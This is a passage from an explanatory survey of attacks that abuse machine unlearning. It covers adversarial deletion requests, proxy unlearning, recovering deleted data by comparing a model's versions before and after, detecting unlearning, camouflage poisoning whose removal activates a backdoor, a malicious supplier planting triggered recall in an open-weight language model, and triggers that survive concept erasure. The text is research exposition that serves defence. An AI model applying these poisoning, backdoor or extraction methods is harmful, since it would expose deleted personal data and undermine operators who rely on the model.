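For a company that plans to publish its model's weights, filtering is the best-supported defense against a danger it can name in advance. Selective gradient masking looks useful where labels are poor, but it needs testing on a much larger model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helps against some attacks made through the prompt.

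Orlovec's request is different because nobody could have known before training that she would make it, and a company can't reserve weights for every person on the web. It can suppress her birthplace now and delete her pages from the training data before the next full training run. It could distill the model sooner, but it should remove her pages from the distillation text too. Otherwise they would still help train the student, even though the student copies the teacher's predictions. None of these steps changes copies of the old weights that people have already downloaded.

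## Abuse of unlearning by attackers

When a company removes data from its model on request, outsiders can use those requests to change the model, and they may be able to compare the versions from before and after each deletion. These risks are the "dark side" in the title of Ling Liu's talk at ICML's MUGen workshop. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) classifies attackers by whether they send deletion requests, use the model, or contribute training data. One person can do all three, which makes an attack stronger.

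The research describes experiments rather than incidents in deployed systems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, judged the immediate risk low because few companies had deployed unlearning, and researchers told regulators much the same in July 2025. Comparing a model's versions from before and after unlearning is the most realistic of these attacks today, because anyone who downloaded an open model may still have the old copy.

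### Deletion requests that damage the model

Unlearning methods normally assume that everything in the forget set came from the training data. Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested what happens when that assumption is false. They made barely visible changes to 10 to 100 training pictures, chosen to do as much damage as possible, and submitted the altered copies for removal from image classifiers by gradient ascent. With full access to the model, they cut its accuracy on new pictures to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet. When they could only query the model's loss, accuracy still fell to 8.5% and 1.3%.

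Adding a retention loss gave hardly any protection. The attack worked less well when pictures prepared on one model were used against another. Ten such pictures lowered the second model's accuracy on retained pictures by up to 68 percentage points, but 100 lowered it by less than 4. All three unlearning methods in the study were forms of gradient ascent, which can ruin a model even when the requests are honest, and the team left language models to later work. A company that retrains from scratch is immune to this attack, because removing a picture that was never in the training data has no effect.

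The obvious defence is to check that the data were used in training. A company could store a short fingerprint of every training picture and reject requests whose pictures don't match one closely enough. But an honest user's copy may also differ slightly from the original, for instance because a program has compressed it again. Huang and colleagues tried six such checks. Most worked fairly well until the attacker limited the size of the alterations. Then the malicious pictures were often closer to the originals than honest users' compressed copies were, so no threshold could separate them.

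A better check is to use the request only to find the matching training picture, then unlearn the stored copy. This keeps altered pictures out, but the company has to keep all its training data and search it for every request. An attacker can also still choose which genuine pictures to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten pictures and found that unlearning the worst set raised the error on retained pictures to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal set.

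Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, applied this kind of attack to language models. They looked for training examples whose removal would make a reasoning model misjudge 20 chosen texts, such as film reviews, and justify the error convincingly. When they also added a short string of tokens to each example, and the deletion request covered 5% of the training data, the attack succeeded three times as often as a random one. Few users could plausibly claim that much of a real model's training data. On TOFU, deletions chosen to harm particular answers removed nearly all of Mistral-7B's overlap with the correct text when the operator used RMU. Random deletions of the same size removed about 38%, so part of the damage came from the unlearning method itself.

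Attackers can also harm a model by sending many removal requests. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes a burst of requests as a denial-of-service attack, since each forced update damages the model a little more. *SoK* notes that the loss of usefulness per removal is often well above 3%. Even at 3%, twenty removals in a row would leave about 54% of the model's original usefulness. A company can limit how many requests it accepts from one person and process the rest in batches, but then honest people wait longer. Batching also doesn't always reduce the damage, as Jang and colleagues found when they made their models forget many passages at once.

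*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes another attack, which is possible when users supply the text to forget. An attacker can use that text to link common, harmless words with forgetting, which makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. The paper proposes that users only name the person or thing to forget, and that the system work out the forget set. This prevents the attack, but the system may include too much or too little in the set.

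### Making a model forget something nobody named

An attacker can abuse unlearning using only names. In November 2026, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* introduced the proxy unlearning attack. The attacker tries to damage what the model knows about a target, without mentioning it, by requesting the removal of other people or things whose representations overlap with the target's.

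The researchers chose these proxies from 100,000 entries in Wikidata. The targets were well-known people and things, medical terms and demographic groups. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the three kinds of target and two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO. The last column is for a repair procedure called SAUP.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After repair |
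|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, which no request named | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Proxies, which the requests named | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated people and things | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Performance on the targets fell about as much as performance on the proxies. In one case, the attacked model answered "What is Nintendo?" by repeating the word "known". Other answers were fluent descriptions of the wrong thing, which a user might well believe. Across Llama and a Qwen model, the attack lowered target scores by an average of 0.33, while the same number of randomly chosen requests lowered them by 0.05. The comparison doesn't show whether the model forgot the random choices as thoroughly as the proxies, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

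An attacker doesn't need access to the model's activations. Proxies selected using a smaller Qwen model lowered target scores on the larger one by 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 with direct access. Honest unlearning requests could accidentally cause the same kind of damage.

SAUP checks each request for overlap with a list of protected subjects. After unlearning, it retrains the model on the affected protected subjects while trying to keep the requested ones suppressed. As the table shows, this restores most of the targets but also brings back part of what users had a right to remove. The company also has to know in advance which subjects to protect.

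A simpler defence is to check that people have the authority to make their requests. On one set of targets, a single proxy lowered the score by 0.12, and sixteen lowered it by 0.42. Hanne Orlovec could justify asking a company to forget her own birthplace, but she would struggle to justify a request about sixteen unrelated people and brands. However, identity checks slow down honest requests and make the company collect more personal data. They also fail if the attacker recruits people who each have a legitimate request.

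### Learning what was deleted by comparing versions

Suppose a model stores only the average salary of five people, which is €50,000. One person asks the company to delete their data, and the company recalculates the average for the other four, which is €45,000. Anyone who saw both figures can work out the deleted salary, since 5 × 50,000 − 4 × 45,000 = 70,000. The company has carried out exact unlearning, and the new model contains no trace of that salary, but the difference between the two versions reveals it.

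More useful models can leak in the same way. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) distinguishes between identifying which record was deleted and reconstructing its contents. It shows that an attacker can do both to a nearest-neighbour classifier just by querying it before and after the deletion. This kind of classifier gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models.

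A change in a language model's probabilities can be evidence of what the deleted data contained. Suppose the old version gives Orlovec's birthplace as "Vienna" with probability 0.35 and "Trieste" with 0.30, and the retrained version gives them 0.40 and 0.10. Both versions favour Vienna, but the probability of "Trieste" fell by two-thirds once her data was removed, which suggests that her data gave Trieste as her birthplace.

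Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an attack in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, which appeared at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They fine-tuned two models on each of three benchmarks, then fine-tuned fresh copies with a tenth of the data left out, which is exact unlearning for that stage of training. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and could see both versions' token probabilities. This table gives the percentage of passages whose second half the attacker recovered word for word.

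| | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5: MUSE | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| Phi-1.5: TOFU | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Phi-1.5: WMDP | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama-2-7B: MUSE | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Llama-2-7B: TOFU | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-7B: WMDP | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Exact unlearning protected the passages from an attacker who had only the new version of the model. For an attacker who also had the old version, the deletion made extraction easier, because comparing the two helped identify what was missing. On Phi-1.5, the success rate more than doubled in two of the three tests. The increase was smaller on Llama-2-7B, where most successful extractions needed only the old version. Comparing the versions also helped less when the old one had trained longer on the data, because it then reproduced more of the text by itself.

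The most direct defence is to withdraw the old version and stop showing token probabilities. Some customers then lose information they use, and those who built products on the old version have to adapt. This defence also comes too late if an attacker has already downloaded the old weights or saved the probabilities for the relevant passages.

Batching helps with very simple models. If two people leave the salary data together, an outsider learns only the sum of their salaries. But Wu, Pang and colleagues found that the size of the forget set made little difference to their attack on language models, apparently because these models memorise passages individually. Batching also delays deletion, and legal deadlines such as California's leave little time to wait.

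Differential privacy protects both versions in advance. It adds random noise during training so that no single example can have much effect on the result. In its basic form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

Pr(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) is in S)

where A is the training procedure. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one example can change any such probability by a factor of at most about 1.11. The guarantee is weaker for someone who appears in many examples. If 20 pages mention Orlovec, the factor for removing them all is e², or about 7.4. Liu, Ye and colleagues note that differential privacy also makes the model less accurate. A language model with strong protection would have learned little from any one page in the first place, which is good for Orlovec's privacy but bad for a model that is supposed to know obscure facts.

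### Detecting that a model has been unlearned

An observer may be able to tell that a company has used unlearning without seeing the old version of the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, also a MUGen talk, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish the answers of original models from those of models made to forget hazardous knowledge with RMU or NPO. It often succeeded even on questions unrelated to that knowledge. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives the following accuracies, where guessing would score 50%.

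| | Questions on the forgotten subject | General-knowledge questions | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Zephyr-7B, from written answers | 99–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| RMU, Yi-34B, from written answers | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B, from written answers | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B, from written answers | – | 54% | – |
| RMU, all four models, from activations | – | generally over 90% | generally over 90% |

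NPO is easy to detect because it changes the model's writing in general. RMU left few signs in the smallest model's answers to unrelated questions, but it was detectable from the activations just before the output. Unlearning was easier to detect from the text of larger models. The classifier judges one answer at a time, so an observer who asks many questions could probably detect unlearning more accurately.

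An attacker who can detect unlearning knows which models are worth trying to recover something from, and detection can also help identify what the company removed. Chen, Pal and colleagues could tell from a model's output statistics whether a piece of text belonged to the forget set, with over 70% accuracy according to Papernotes. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that this can expose sensitive training data and the developer's internal policies even if the model no longer reveals the forgotten facts. For example, someone who discovers that a company made its model forget passages about Orlovec's birthplace learns that the company had such passages and that somebody wanted them removed.

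The classifier must be trained on examples from original and unlearned models. When Chen, Pal and colleagues trained it only on questions about the forgotten subject, its accuracy for Llama on general-knowledge questions fell from 79% to 52%. A classifier trained on Llama also worked poorly on other models. Other unlearning methods may leave fewer or different signs.

The paper offers no defence. Hiding activations would help a provider that uses RMU on a small model, but outside researchers would lose access to them. Hiding them also wouldn't change NPO's effect on the text. Retraining should avoid these signs, since the new model never undergoes either method. Distillation is less promising, because the student probably copies the signs from the teacher.

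### Poison that a deletion request releases

An attacker who contributes training data can plant a harmful behavior that a later deletion activates. Some of the attacker's examples train the model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. Others, called camouflage, counteract this effect, so the model behaves normally when the company tests it. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage, and the trigger works once the company has removed its influence from the model.

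*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) did this with image classifiers, using only correctly labelled pictures so that checking the labels would reveal nothing wrong. Deleting a small part of the camouflage was enough to activate the backdoor. In tests with several unlearning algorithms on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the trigger worked less often than those of other backdoor attacks before unlearning, and more often than them afterwards. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes the reverse, where the attacker uses a backdoor and then has it removed through a deletion request, presumably leaving less for investigators to find.

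Verifying that the data were used doesn't help here, since the camouflage really was in the training set. Exact unlearning doesn't help either. Retraining without the camouflage produces a model that has learned from the poison alone, which is just what the attacker wants. (This differs from ordinary poisoning, where the difficulty is that unlearning fails to remove the poison.)

A company can test for triggers after every deletion as well as before release, but these tests take time and may miss a trigger that nobody knows to look for. It could also respond to a suspicious request by deleting everything from the same contributor, including the poison. It would lose some good data, though, and an attacker can evade this by using two accounts. Differential privacy would limit the effect of a few poisoned examples, but with the same loss of accuracy described earlier.

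With language models, the threat can come from whoever carries out the unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) considers a malicious supplier that unlearns an open-weight model and releases it as compliant with deletion requests. The supplier can poison part of the forget set so that the model appears to have forgotten the material but reproduces it when the prompt contains a trigger. A company that needs to rely on the removal can do the unlearning itself from weights it trusts, but then it has to pay for the computation and expertise.

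### Hidden triggers that survive concept erasure

Concept erasure in image generators mostly cuts the link between a name and a picture. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) added a second link before the erasure by training Stable Diffusion to draw a target celebrity or object when the prompt contained an unrelated trigger. After someone else, acting in good faith, erased the target's name from the model, the name no longer produced the target, but the trigger often still did.

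They tested six erasure methods, three of which search for other ways the model could produce the erased concept. The table shows the highest success rates achieved by an attacker who can change the model's weights and by one who can only add mislabelled pictures to its training data.

| | Attacker changes the weights | Attacker adds training data |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Objects | 94.4% | 92.7% |
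| Increase in explicit images | 16-fold | 6-fold |

These are the attacker's best results. The strongest attack on the weights succeeded an average of 71.6% of the time for objects. In the data attack, poisoned pictures made up 1% of the data in a long fine-tuning run, a much larger share than one person could easily add to a dataset scraped from the web. However, the attack also worked on FLUX, a generator with a newer design, so it doesn't depend on Stable Diffusion's older design.

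Even the methods that search for other ways to elicit the concept failed, presumably because they look for prompts related to it, while an attacker can choose any trigger. A developer can reduce the risk by starting from a model with a known history, which rules out many of the free models shared online. To guard against poisoned data, the developer can search the training pictures for the celebrity's face instead of relying on captions, since the poisoned captions don't mention her. This requires running face recognition on every training picture, including pictures of people who never agreed to be identified.
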